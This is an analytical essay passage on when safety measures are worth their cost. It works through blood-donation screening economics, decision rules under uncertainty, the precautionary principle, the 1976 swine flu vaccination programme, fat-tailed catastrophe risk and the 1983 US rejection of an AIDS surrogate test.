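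Jackson, Busch and colleagues (2003), in *The cost-effectiveness of NAT for HIV, HCV, and HBV in whole-blood donations*, estimated that gene testing for HIV and hepatitis C would cost the United States $155 million a year if donations were tested in pools and $428 million if they were tested individually. The testing would avert 4 to 7 HIV infections and 56 to 59 hepatitis C infections. Adding hepatitis B would cost another $39 million to $130 million and avert 9 to 37 infections. The lower figures are presumably for pooled testing, which is less sensitive. On that assumption, the costs per infection averted are as follows:

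| Viruses | Pooled testing | Individual testing | Step from pooled to individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV and hepatitis C | $2.6 million | $6.5 million | $45.5 million |
| Hepatitis B | $4.3 million | $3.5 million | $3.3 million |
| All three | $2.8 million | $5.4 million | $10.7 million |

For HIV and hepatitis C, individual testing averts only six more infections than pooled testing and costs another $273 million. That is about $45.5 million for each additional infection averted, seven times individual testing's average of $6.5 million. For hepatitis B, individual testing finds many more cases than pooled testing because the virus multiplies slowly and can be too scarce to detect in a diluted pool.

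Jackson and colleagues put the whole programme at $4.7 million to $11.2 million per QALY and called its cost-effectiveness "poor". Even the lower figure is about nine times the $520,000 per year of life that a $12 million VSL can imply, and it exceeds the thresholds that health systems use by far more. Later American estimates, from 2014, were lower, at about $1.3 million per QALY for pooled testing and $3.6 million for individual testing. Both estimates compare gene testing with antibody tests alone, so moving from pooled to individual testing must cost more than $3.6 million per QALY.

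The rarity of infections averted by gene testing only partly explains these ratios. Dividing Jackson and colleagues' cost per averted infection by their cost per QALY suggests that averting an infection saves only about half a QALY. Many transfusion patients are old or very ill, and hepatitis C usually takes decades to do serious harm. The invented blood service example in the first section used a loss of ten QALYs per infection, which would be far too high for most of these patients.

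Borkent-Raven, Janssen and colleagues (2012), in *Cost-effectiveness of additional blood screening tests in the Netherlands*, found similar ratios for the same three viruses, at €5.20 million per QALY with pools of six and €4.65 million with individual testing. Individual testing is more thorough and has the lower ratio, so a service willing to pay for pools of six should be willing to pay for individual tests too. Small pools save less money than the large American ones, which probably explains why the Dutch and American results differ.

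The Dutch figures for HTLV are much more extreme. This virus causes leukaemia or a disabling spinal disease in a small minority of carriers, usually decades after infection. Testing every donation for HTLV antibodies costs €45.2 million per QALY, while testing only new donors costs €2.23 million. Repeat tests add little because a regular donor who has tested negative once is unlikely to catch the virus later.

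The average of €45.2 million per QALY understates the cost of those repeat tests because it includes testing new donors, which costs much less per QALY. If new donors account for nine-tenths of the benefit, extending the test to everyone else costs about €430 million per QALY. Testing only blood meant for children, who have more years in which to fall ill, still costs €27 million per QALY, so it would make more sense to limit the test to new donors than to particular patients.

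### Zika

In 2016, during a Zika epidemic in the Americas, the FDA told blood services to test every donation individually for the virus. Zika is usually mild in adults but can cause severe brain damage in a fetus and, rarely, Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. The American Red Cross then found only 1 infected donation in about 480,000. Even at the invented service's price of $5 per test, finding each infected donation would cost about $2.4 million, and the blood might not have made anyone ill.

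At the Zika infection rates of 2016 and 2017, transfusions of unscreened blood in the 50 states would be expected to cause one case of Guillain-Barré syndrome every 84 years and one case of congenital Zika syndrome every 176 years. No testing policy for the 50 states, even one limited to higher-risk donors, was worth its cost at a threshold of $1 million per quality-adjusted life year (QALY).

Puerto Rico had much more Zika. Testing every donation there was good value compared with no testing but poor value compared with more selective policies, because enough donations were infected to justify the expense only in the months with the most mosquitoes.

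The FDA allowed pooled testing in July 2018 and withdrew its recommendation to test for Zika in May 2021. The long delay is better evidence of over-provision than the original decision to test. In 2016 no one knew how many donors carried the virus, and temporary testing was a reasonable way to find out. But by 2018 the blood services had results from millions of donations.

### Why blood services pay so much

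No other branch of medicine routinely pays millions of dollars for a QALY. Borkent-Raven and colleagues note that the Netherlands and other countries use tests that cost this much anyway, and ask policy makers to be more explicit about what they find acceptable. Defenders of the spending mostly cite benefits that QALYs don't measure.

Public trust is probably the most important of these. If patients came to fear transfusions, some would refuse blood they needed, and the harm could easily exceed that of a few infections. This benefit is hard to measure, but we can calculate how large it would have to be to justify the testing. By Jackson and colleagues' figures, pooled testing for all three viruses costs $194 million a year and gains about 41 QALYs. At $200,000 each, those QALYs are worth about $8 million. Trust would have to be worth the other $186 million, or about $12 for each of roughly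 15 million donations.

A loss of trust is somewhat plausible for HIV, since a single infected patient can make national news. It is much less plausible for HTLV, which most patients have never heard of. Neither case is evidence that trust would suffer if a service tested samples in pools instead of individually.

Patients also can't inspect the blood they receive, and many are in no position to refuse it. This is a good reason to hold blood services to a higher standard than sellers of ski equipment. But a patient whose hospital cuts back elsewhere to pay for a blood test hasn't agreed to the risk from those cuts either. The $194 million would buy about 1,900 QALYs if spent on treatments that cost $100,000 per QALY, compared with 41 from the gene tests. This comparison matters most where the health budget is fixed, as in England. In the United States, some of the savings would lower hospitals'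 costs rather than pay for other care.

The memory of AIDS explains a lot of the behaviour. Infected blood gave HIV to thousands of patients in the early 1980s, after American blood banks had rejected a surrogate test for it in 1983. French officials later went on trial over infected blood, and Britain held a public inquiry that covered its delay in screening for hepatitis C. An official who approves an unnecessary test risks nothing comparable, because nobody can identify the patients who lose out. This difference in risk is a reason to expect too much testing, but it doesn't justify the excess.

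AIDS also supports a better argument, that the next dangerous virus may already be in the blood supply. A gene test for hepatitis C won't detect that virus, because the test detects only the sequences it was designed for. Methods that work on many agents at once, such as pathogen inactivation, offer more protection. Pathogen inactivation treats the blood to disable viruses and bacteria, and American estimates put its cost for platelets at more than $1 million per QALY. Gene testing does give blood services the laboratories and trained staff to adapt quickly, as they did for Zika. That is a reason to maintain the capacity to test, which services can do without running every available test on every donation.

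Together, these arguments make a reasonable case for pooled HIV testing, which is expensive but whose failures are notorious. They don't come close to justifying HTLV tests on every donation from regular donors, or Zika tests across the 50 states once the infection rate was known.

### A rare disease with a better case

A test for a very rare harm can still be worth its cost. About 1 in 58,000 American babies has *severe combined immunodeficiency*, a group of inherited disorders that leave a child almost without an immune system. Most of these babies look healthy at birth, but without treatment, infections usually kill them in their first two years. A bone marrow transplant works best before the first serious infection, so early diagnosis is very important. Hospitals already take a few drops of blood from newborns to test for other diseases, and laboratories can use the same sample for this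 one.

Suppose the extra test costs $6 per baby, including follow-up of false alarms. Finding one affected child then costs about $350,000. Suppose also that early diagnosis raises the chance of survival by 30 percentage points, and each survivor gains about 30 QALYs after discounting. The test then gains nine QALYs per affected child, at about $39,000 per QALY, which many health systems would accept. The survival gain is the weakest of these assumptions, but even with a gain of only 10 points, the cost would be about $117,000 per QALY.

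Pooled gene testing of blood costs about 120 times as much per QALY as testing newborns. Averted infections are nearly four times rarer than affected babies, and testing a donation costs about twice as much as testing a baby. Together, these differences explain a factor of about eight. The remaining factor of 15 comes from how much health each person gains, since a newborn can gain most of a lifetime while the average transfusion patient gains about six months.

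### When a test has done its job

A test can lose its value when a better one arrives. In 1986 and 1987, American blood banks added two surrogate tests for a form of hepatitis whose cause nobody had found. The first measured ALT, a liver enzyme that leaks into the blood when the liver is damaged. The second looked for antibodies to the core of the hepatitis B virus, because donors with one infection often had the other. *Infectious Disease Testing for Blood Transfusions*, a summary of a 1995 consensus conference at the US National Institutes of Health, reports that surrogate tests may have prevented 30% to 40% of hepatitis cases after transfusion.

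Researchers then identified the hepatitis C virus, which caused at least 90% of the unexplained cases, and manufacturers developed a direct antibody test. The panel found that ALT testing added little or nothing once the antibody test was in use. ALT testing was cheap to run, but it made blood banks discard about 200,000 usable units a year and turn away about 150,000 donors, some of them permanently. At the invented service's $100 per unit, the discarded blood alone would cost $20 million. The panel recommended dropping ALT testing, though a review that credited it with its earlier successes might have kept it.

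The same panel was more cautious about syphilis. No one had seen a transfusion transmit it for many years, and refrigeration kills the bacterium within days. But the panel didn't know whether screening, refrigeration or the antibiotics that many patients receive explained the absence of cases, so it recommended keeping the test. That may have been right for a cheap test, particularly because blood services store platelets at room temperature. The same reasoning, however, would justify keeping almost any test forever, because an absence of cases can mean either that the test works or that it was never needed.

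One remedy is to set in advance a harm rate below which a required test becomes optional. This applies the break-even rate from the first section to tests already in use. From the start of HIV testing in 1985 until it dropped Zika testing, the FDA never ended a requirement to screen blood for an infection, although it let blood services replace particular tests.

American blood services run three tests for hepatitis B. The oldest, used since 1970, detects the surface antigen, a protein on the virus's outer coat. The other two detect core antibodies and the virus's genetic material. *Hepatitis B Surface Antigen Testing Does Not Increase Safety*, a position paper from the blood services association America's Blood Centers, proposes dropping the surface antigen test, which costs $15 million to $22.5 million a year. Researchers who examined almost 13 million donations found no infectious unit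 that the other two tests would have missed. After a further 22.4 million donations, they estimated that dropping the test would add less than 1 infection per 4 million donations.

The association's members pay for the test, so they have an interest in the answer, and the case against the test is weaker than the paper's title suggests. At the upper limit of risk, 1 in 4 million, there would be almost four infections a year among 15 million donations. Preventing each one would cost at least $4 million, about what Jackson and colleagues estimated for preventing a hepatitis B infection with pooled gene testing. The true risk may be much lower, in which case the test is very poor value.

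The proposal also relies on the other two tests staying in place. Jackson and colleagues suggested recovering some of the cost of gene testing by dropping the core antibody test. A service that followed both suggestions would have only the gene test, and the estimate of less than 1 in 4 million wouldn't apply. It would also lack the kind of test that the British working group recommended adding.

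## Deciding when the harm rate is unknown

Blood services could eventually judge Zika testing by their own results. But organisations often have to decide whether to buy a safeguard before anyone has results like these, and sometimes the harm they fear has never happened.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* defines a decision under *risk* as one where people know the possible outcomes and can put a probability on each. Under *uncertainty*, they know the outcomes but can't state the probabilities with confidence, and under *ignorance*, they don't know all the outcomes. A blood service choosing a test for a well-studied virus faces something close to risk. The British hepatitis B group, whose two models gave results that differed fivefold, faced uncertainty. Blood services in 1980 were ignorant of HIV, because doctors had not yet described AIDS.

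### Four rules on one table

Suppose a company is about to release a product that may have a defect, and the defect would cause $2 billion of harm. A safeguard costs $50 million. It prevents the harm from the usual form of the defect but does nothing about a rarer form. The costs, in millions of dollars, are as follows:

| | No defect | Usual defect | Rarer defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
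| Safeguard | 50 | 50 | 2,050 |

*Expected value* uses the company's best guess at the probabilities. If the usual defect has a 5% chance, the safeguard prevents 0.05 × $2 billion = $100 million of harm on average, so it is worth its $50 million cost. If the chance is 1%, the safeguard prevents only $20 million on average, and the company should not buy it. The rarer defect doesn't affect the choice, because it costs $2 billion with or without the safeguard.

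*Break-even reasoning* works out how likely the harm must be for the safeguard to pay for itself, as the first section did for blood tests. Here, the usual defect must have a probability of at least 50 / 2,000, or 2.5%. A rough range for the probability is enough to settle the decision if all of it lies on one side of the break-even point, as with Australia's hepatitis C test. If experts' guesses run from 0.1% to 10%, the decision remains unsettled, but they know they need to find out whether the probability is at least 2.5%.

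*Maximin* means choosing the option with the best worst case, regardless of probabilities. The worst-case loss is $2 billion without the safeguard and $2.05 billion with it, so a company following maximin would reject the safeguard to save $50 million when it would lose $2 billion anyway. If the safeguard worked against both forms of the defect, the company would buy it at any price below $2 billion, however unlikely the defect was.

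The *minimax regret* rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option in the same column. Going without the safeguard has a maximum regret of $1,950 million, in the middle column. Buying it has a maximum regret of $50 million, in the other two columns, so it is the better choice under this rule.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a similar example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake is dying, and adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail, but would certainly harm animals that drink the water. Minimax regret favours treating the lake. Maximin favours leaving it alone, because the worst result of treatment is a dead lake and sick animals. Hansson thinks maximin gives the properly cautious answer. Others prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight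 to the benefits lost through caution. Their argument seems stronger, since maximin bases the whole decision on the one scenario in which the lake can't be saved.

Using either rule can amount to assuming a probability, even though neither rule states one. If the safeguard works against every form of the defect, using maximin is equivalent to treating the defect as certain. Under minimax regret, the safeguard is worth buying at any price up to $1 billion, half the possible harm, which is the same limit as under expected value if the defect had a 50% chance. Both assumptions are very strange for a rare harm.

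The choice under minimax regret can also change when someone adds an option that nobody would take. If the fully effective safeguard costs $1.1 billion, the choice is to go without it, because buying it could waste $1.1 billion, while going without could cost only $900 million more than buying. Suppose there were also a third option that costs $3 billion if there is no defect and nothing if there is. The lowest possible cost with a defect would then be zero, so the regret of going without would rise to $2 billion, and the choice would be to buy the safeguard.

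The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin only under conditions taken from John Rawls. The probabilities must be unknown or very unreliable, the decision-makers must care little about gains beyond the guaranteed minimum, and the rejected options must have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner also requires the threats to be "realistic". These limits make the rule much more sensible, but judging whether a threat is realistic requires at least a rough estimate of its probability.

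Break-even reasoning is usually the most useful of the four when the harm rate is uncertain, because it doesn't require a precise estimate and it shows whether the uncertainty could change the decision.

### What a test is worth

When the doubt does matter, the company may be able to pay for a test before it decides. The *value of information* is how much the test lowers the expected cost of the decision. For simplicity, suppose now that the safeguard works against every form of the defect, and that the defect has a 5% chance of being present.

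If the company doesn't run a test, skipping the safeguard has an expected cost of 0.05 × $2 billion = $100 million. The safeguard costs $50 million, so the company should buy it.

Now suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the company buys the safeguard only after a positive result. There are four possibilities:

| Product and result | Probability | Cost if it happens | Expected cost |
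|---|---|---|---|
| Defect, positive | 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% | $50 million | $2.25 million |
| No defect, positive | 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5% | $50 million | $4.75 million |
| Defect, negative | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% | $2 billion | $10 million |
| No defect, negative | 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% | 0 | 0 |

The total is $17 million, so the test saves $50 million − $17 million = $33 million on average, which is the most the company should pay for it. A perfect test would cut the expected cost to 0.05 × $50 million = $2.5 million, so it would be worth $47.5 million.

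The company also needs to check that it should act on the test result. After a positive result, the chance of a defect is 4.5 / (4.5 + 9.5), or about 32%. After a negative one, it is 0.5 / (0.5 + 85.5), or about 0.6%. The 2.5% break-even point lies between these, so the company should buy the safeguard only if the result is positive.

A test is worth nothing if its result can't change the decision, however accurate it is. If the chance of a defect before testing were below about 0.3%, it would stay under 2.5% even after a positive result, and the company would never buy the safeguard. If the chance were above about 19%, it would stay over 2.5% even after a negative result, and the company would always buy the safeguard. The test is worth most, $39 million, when the starting probability is exactly 2.5%. Information is therefore most valuable when an organisation has no idea which way to decide,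 and much less valuable when it is unsure only of the exact probability.

Sensitivity matters more than specificity in this example. Lowering the sensitivity to 80% reduces the test's value to about $23 million, while lowering the specificity to 80% reduces it only to about $28 million. If the sensitivity is below 56%, the test has no value at a starting probability of 5%, because a negative result doesn't lower the probability enough to justify going without the safeguard. The need for high sensitivity is a serious problem for harms that have never happened, because developers may have no truly dangerous items on which to measure it.

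The $33 million includes all of the harm, whoever suffers it, so a firm that bears only part of the loss would value the same test differently. The 40-to-1 ratio of the $2 billion loss to the $50 million safeguard can also help determine how many trials a test should include.

### Better safe than sorry

The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules for acting before the evidence is complete. Governments adopted a weak version in the Rio Declaration at a 1992 United Nations conference. Under this version, when there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Expected value also supports acting without certainty. For example, it implies that the company above should spend $50 million on a defect that is 95% likely not to exist.

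The Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists wrote in 1998, is much stronger. It calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even when scientists haven't fully established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity rather than on the public.

The law professor Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version of the principle forbids everything, including doing nothing. A regulator that keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has proved it safe protects some patients from side effects, but exposes others to the disease the drug would have treated. Allowing the drug and withholding it both threaten health, so the principle rules out both. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they look at only some of the dangers.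 They notice losses more than missed gains, tend to think nature is harmless, and worry about vivid disasters without asking how likely they are. He calls the last habit *probability neglect*.

One reply to Sunstein is that the dangers of acting and not acting are often unequal. If a precaution costs money and the threat is a catastrophe, Gardiner's conditions can favour the precaution without counting equally against action and inaction. This answers Sunstein's objection in some cases, but only by narrowing the principle so that it no longer covers every threat of harm.

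Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the principle as a rule that places the burden of proof on firms, so that they research the dangers of their products before regulators have to deal with them. This is a good reason for such a rule, since a manufacturer can usually test its own product more cheaply than anyone else can. But the regulator still has to decide how much proof is enough, which requires comparing the harm of approving a dangerous product with the harm of refusing a safe one.

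Other defenders of the precautionary principle apply it to beliefs instead of actions, and say regulators should require less evidence to accept a serious danger than to accept a benefit. The philosopher Martin Peterson argues that the principle can only guide beliefs, because as a rule for action it conflicts with accepted requirements of rational choice. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* questions this argument. Critics of the belief version worry that it will distort what regulators think is true. Regulators can be cautious more simply by using expected value, estimating the probability of harm as honestly as possible and letting the size of the loss justify the precaution.

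### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976 a new influenza virus spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans, and hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study commissioned by the US health secretary, reports that by March investigators had found 13 sick recruits and signs of up to 500 infections, but no spread between people anywhere else in the world.

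The government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Most of them put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they didn't tell one another. David Sencer, the director of the CDC, then sent the government a memo that called widespread swine flu "a strong possibility" and proposed vaccinating all 213 million Americans. When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, an official answered, "Unknown." Mathews took this to mean the probability was greater than zero, which he thought was enough to act on. President Gerald Ford announced the programme later that month.

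Reuel Stallones, one of the advisers, explained his reasoning with a four-cell table that showed the outcomes with and without a pandemic, and with and without a vaccination programme. The public suffers avoidable harm in only one cell, where a pandemic comes and there is no programme. The table assumes that the vaccine is free and harmless. Under that assumption, vaccination is never the worse choice, so no sensible rule could reject it.

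The case for the programme was much less clear once costs were included. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion. The programme's budget was $137 million (Sencer and Millar, 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*). If vaccination prevented the whole loss, the break-even probability would be about 2.3%, close to the bottom of the advisers' range. If it prevented only a third of the loss, the break-even probability would be almost 7%, and only some of the advisers' private guesses would have been high enough to support the programme.

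Whether vaccination was worth the cost therefore depended heavily on how many people accepted the vaccine. Schoenbaum and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of an epidemic and found that offering the vaccine to everyone was not the best policy. Offering it only to adults aged 25 and over was worth the cost if more than 59% of them accepted. In August, a Gallup poll found that 53% of Americans intended to get the vaccine. About 45 million eventually did, roughly a fifth of the population.

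The strong precautionary principle would have been no help, for the reason Sunstein gives. It required mass vaccination as a precaution against the virus, but it also forbade injecting 200 million people before anyone had proved the vaccine safe. Assigning the burden of proof doesn't settle the matter either, because the government could be asked to show that its vaccine was safe, but there was no one to ask for proof that the virus was harmless. The weak version, under which officials shouldn't wait for certainty, was reasonable but gave them no way to decide whether to use the vaccine or only make it.

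Producing the vaccine and injecting people with it were separate decisions, and only the first was urgent. Manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the coming season's supply. They were about to slaughter the roosters, after which they couldn't have resumed production for several months. The government didn't have to decide in March whether to start injecting people in the summer. Russell Alexander, one of the advisers, asked what evidence would make the government stop and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

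Waiting would have worked like the test in the product example, because another season without cases would have been evidence against a pandemic. But it was risky, because the vaccine took two weeks to give protection and CDC staff thought air travel could spread the virus across the country faster than clinics could respond. This worry has some support, since the programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks and at that pace would have needed most of a year to reach everyone. A stockpile would not have saved much money, since $100 million of the $134 million in Sencer's original estimate was for the vaccine. Its main advantage would have been to spare people side effects that nobody yet knew about.

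By late July no one in the world had reported a case of swine flu for six months, and most specialists thought that a pandemic was becoming less likely every week. Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, whether anything had changed. Cooper said that a pandemic was still possible and that its probability was still unknown. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that an unknown probability can't fall. If the advisers had said 10% in March, Cooper could have given a lower number in July, and Ford would have had a reason to reconsider.

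Vaccination began on 1 October and stopped on 16 December, after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome among vaccinated people. The pandemic did not occur. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) puts the extra risk for adults at just under 1 case per 100,000 vaccinations, which would mean at most about 450 cases among 45 million people.

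This side effect doesn't show that the March decision was wrong, even with hindsight about the vaccine. Sencer's memo gave the 1918 death toll as more than 400 per 100,000 Americans. If the vaccine gave full protection, then at a 1 in 400 chance of another such pandemic it would have prevented, on average, as many deaths as it caused cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which most people survive. But few of the advisers expected anything so severe. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that some may have had in mind a 2% chance of a pandemic and a 2% chance that, if one came, it would be severe, or 1 in 2,500 overall. At those odds, the injections would have had to be justified mainly by their protection against milder pandemics.

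The World Health Organization chose to wait and see. Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, attributes this choice to its member states' limited capacity to produce vaccine, so it may not reflect better judgement than Ford's.

Making the vaccine was a defensible precaution, but committing the country in March to using it, with no plan for a review, was much harder to justify. Sencer and Donald Millar, who helped to run the programme, argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, although they concede that the decision to begin immunisation deserves "serious question and debate". Their principle supports buying the vaccine more strongly than injecting it, because once injections began, overreacting could also kill people. Neustadt and Fineberg recommend asking experts for explicit probabilities or, if they refuse, asking what evidence would change the plan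 and what the new plan would be.

### When the worst cases dominate

Mathews thought that a possible repeat of 1918 justified action at any probability above zero. A related argument in climate economics has a mathematical basis. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) proposed a *dismal theorem*, according to which the expected loss from a catastrophic risk is, under certain conditions, infinite, however unlikely the worst outcomes are.

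The argument depends on how fast probabilities fall as losses grow. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing $1 billion, which gives an expected loss of $10 million. Larger losses are also possible, each ten times the size of the one before. The table shows how much each loss adds to the total expected loss if the probability falls by a factor of 100, 10 or 5 from one loss to the next.

| Loss | Falls 100-fold | Falls 10-fold | Falls 5-fold |
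|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $10 billion | $1 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| $100 billion | $100,000 | $10 million | $40 million |
| $1 trillion | $10,000 | $10 million | $80 million |
| $10 trillion | $1,000 | $10 million | $160 million |

In the 100-fold column, the total never goes much above $11 million, so an analyst can ignore the largest losses. In the other two columns, the total grows without limit as the analyst adds rows. A distribution whose probabilities fall this slowly has a *fat tail*.

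Weitzman argues that limited data can create a fat tail where there seemed to be a thin one. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve. An analyst who knows its exact mean and spread puts the chance of a result at least five standard deviations above the mean at about 1 in 3.5 million. If the analyst has to estimate both from six observations and has no other information, the standard Bayesian method puts the chance at about 1 in 350, because the true spread may be much larger than the sample suggests. More data would help, but nobody can collect much on climates that humans have never experienced.

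The argument also depends on how bad the losses are. Economists usually assume that a dollar matters more to people the poorer they are. In Weitzman's formulas, the value of one more dollar rises without limit as people approach having nothing. If the probability of larger losses falls too slowly to offset this rise, the expected loss is infinite. Weitzman prevented this by capping the loss with a number that works like a VSL for a whole civilisation, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap. He concluded that fat tails can easily matter more to climate policy than the long-debated *discount rate*, which determines how much less analysts count harms in the distant future.

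His fellow economist William Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under conditions that many uncertain situations don't meet. The tail has to be fat enough, the possible loss has to be unlimited, and people have to regard the approach of total ruin as infinitely bad. If the loss has a ceiling, the expected loss is finite. The assumption about ruin is also hard to accept, because it implies that society should give up nearly everything it has to remove even the smallest chance of losing everything. As the VSL calculations showed, people can't pay more than they can raise, and they accept small risks of death every day.

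Weitzman (2011) told critics that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its particular mathematical form. This is a reasonable defence. In the 5-fold column, stopping at $10 trillion gives a finite expected loss of $310 million, but more than half of that comes from the last row. Adding a possible loss of $100 trillion would roughly double the expected loss. An analyst can always get a finite answer by choosing where to stop, but may have very little evidence for the choice.

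Nordhaus conceded that Weitzman had made an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions. He wrote that on extreme events the data often "speak softly or not at all", in a passage quoted by the blog The Old Canard (2014). Anthoff and Tol, in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, treat the fatness of the tail as something to estimate. Estimating it can show whether a particular climate model produces infinite expected losses, but not whether the model includes the right catastrophes. The economists Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz told The Intercept that nobody can act as though the probabilities of extreme climate damage were known, and they criticised Nordhaus's models for neglecting such damage.

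When the largest losses account for most of the total, an expected value reflects the analyst's assumptions more than the safeguard's worth. It helps to show how the result changes with the assumed maximum loss and the probabilities assigned to extreme losses, and to compare safeguards by how much they reduce the chance of the worst outcomes for a given cost, though neither step gives a single correct budget.

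### Ignoring tiny probabilities

A simple solution is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. People already do something like this when they cross the road without thinking about meteorites. It also protects them from what philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens an enormous disaster if you refuse. You think the threat is almost certainly empty, but if you multiply the probability by the loss, the stranger can always make paying look like the better choice by threatening something worse.

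Tiny probabilities are also hard to estimate. An engineer may calculate that a failure has a 1 in a billion chance, but if one such calculation in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, the chance of a mistake matters far more than the calculated figure. And if remote possibilities count, they include the possibility that a safeguard itself causes some vast harm. Without evidence, nobody can tell whether that is more or less likely than the safeguard preventing one.

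The main problem with a threshold is that the same danger can be above or below it, depending on how someone divides it. The risk from dropping the old hepatitis B test is at most 1 in 4 million donations. Blood services that ignored anything rarer than 1 in a million would count that risk as zero, although it could mean several infections a year. If a thousand factories each had a 1 in 2 million chance of a disaster, they could all ignore it under the same threshold, although their combined chance would be about 1 in 2,000.

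Philosophers have also shown that any threshold leads to odd choices just above it. Suppose you face a loss that is certain to happen, and a change would make it ten times as large but reduce its probability by 1%. Most people would say this makes things worse. If you say the same each time the change is repeated, then after 2,000 steps you must consider a vastly larger loss with a probability of about 1 in 500 million worse than the original certain one. To avoid this conclusion, you have to say that at some step a 1% reduction in probability outweighs a tenfold increase in the loss, and it is hard to say why it should be that step.

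This argument is less convincing for money or deaths, which can't increase tenfold 2,000 times. For practical decisions, the source of a probability matters more than its size. The hepatitis B estimate is tiny but deserves attention because it comes from about 35 million donations, while the mugger's threat has no evidence behind it. Many severe harms fall between these two, with a plausible cause but hardly any record. The swine flu advisers' private range of 2% to 20% for such a harm was only a guess, but Ford could have compared it with a break-even probability, which he couldn't do with "unknown".

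## The AIDS surrogate test rejected in the United States in 1983

On 4 January 1983 the CDC proposed that American blood services test every donation for antibodies to the core of the hepatitis B virus. The cause of AIDS was still unknown, so there was no direct test for it, but most people with AIDS had once had hepatitis B. The blood services rejected the idea, and a second attempt failed in December. A direct test arrived in March 1985, after thousands of patients had caught HIV from transfusions.

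The fullest account of these decisions is *HIV and the Blood Supply* (1995), by the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health. The Institute's 14-member committee interviewed 76 people and reviewed over 700 documents, without trying to assign blame. The report gives enough evidence to work out how common infected donations had to be for the test to be worth its cost, a calculation that apparently nobody made in 1983.

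### What officials knew

Doctors first described AIDS in 1981. By 10 December 1982 the CDC had counted 788 cases, mostly among gay men and people who injected drugs. It had also found seven confirmed cases and one suspected case among people with haemophilia, who used a clotting concentrate made from the pooled plasma of thousands of donors. In San Francisco, a baby who had needed many transfusions in his first month of life appeared to have AIDS, and one of his 19 donors had since developed it.

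CDC scientists realized that if the baby had caught the disease from the donor's platelets, people could pass it on before they felt ill, and the illness could take a long time to appear. They also knew that more than 90% of the patients in each affected group had signs of past hepatitis.

Some doctors still doubted that blood was responsible. Thousands of people with haemophilia had used the concentrate and only a few had AIDS, so these doctors thought the concentrate itself might have weakened patients' immune systems.

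The core antibody test was a *surrogate test*, which detects something correlated with the danger when no direct test exists. Hepatitis B and AIDS both spread through sex and shared needles, so a donor exposed to one was more likely to have been exposed to the other. According to *The Report*, John Barbara, a British blood scientist, told the Infected Blood Inquiry that virologists used to say these viruses "hunt in packs". The test was also new, and *Medical Virology of Hepatitis B* dates the first commercial version to 1982.

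### The meeting in Atlanta

More than 200 people came to the CDC's meeting on 4 January, including blood bankers, haemophilia doctors and representatives of plasma companies and gay rights groups. The CDC wanted blood services to run the core antibody test and to ask male donors whether they had ever had sex with a man. Two days later, Donald Francis, a CDC virologist, estimated that the test and a set of donor exclusions would together remove over 75% of infected donors.

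Almost every group objected to something. Blood bankers thought the test would cost too much and waste good blood, and that the question would insult volunteers. Gay groups called the question discriminatory, although some of their representatives would have accepted a test. Francis tried to get agreement on a deadline, or on a number of transfusion cases that would trigger action. This was a sensible request, much like Russell Alexander's about swine flu, but the meeting ended without any agreement.

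The CDC also had a credibility problem. FDA officials doubted the competence of some CDC staff, and the swine flu programme may have deepened their doubts. An internal Red Cross memo quoted by the Institute of Medicine claimed that the "CDC increasingly needs a major epidemic to justify its existence".

On 13 January the three main blood organisations jointly recommended asking donors about symptoms of AIDS but rejected any question about sexual preference. In March the government asked people in high-risk groups, including gay men with multiple partners, not to donate, but it didn't recommend the surrogate test or direct questions about sex. Plasma companies had already begun to ask such questions, perhaps partly because they feared lawsuits and competitors' advertising.

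### How many infected donors would it have caught?

The CDC claimed that the test would detect 90% of donors with AIDS. Its critics cited studies that suggested 25% to 40%. Neither figure was a good estimate of the test's sensitivity.

The 90% figure came from gay men with AIDS at a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases. These patients had probably been exposed to hepatitis B far more than the average infected blood donor, so the figure was likely too high. The CDC also never published the data. The Institute's committee searched for an account from 1982 to 1984 that described the patients or the methods, and found none.

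The critics published their data, but they had tested the wrong group for estimating the test's sensitivity. In New York, for example, the antibody was found in 12% of donors who had privately marked their blood "for research only" and 6% of other donors. Most of the research-only donors presumably didn't have HIV, so the 12% is little evidence of how many infected donors would have tested positive. Estimates of sensitivity based on such groups were bound to be too low.

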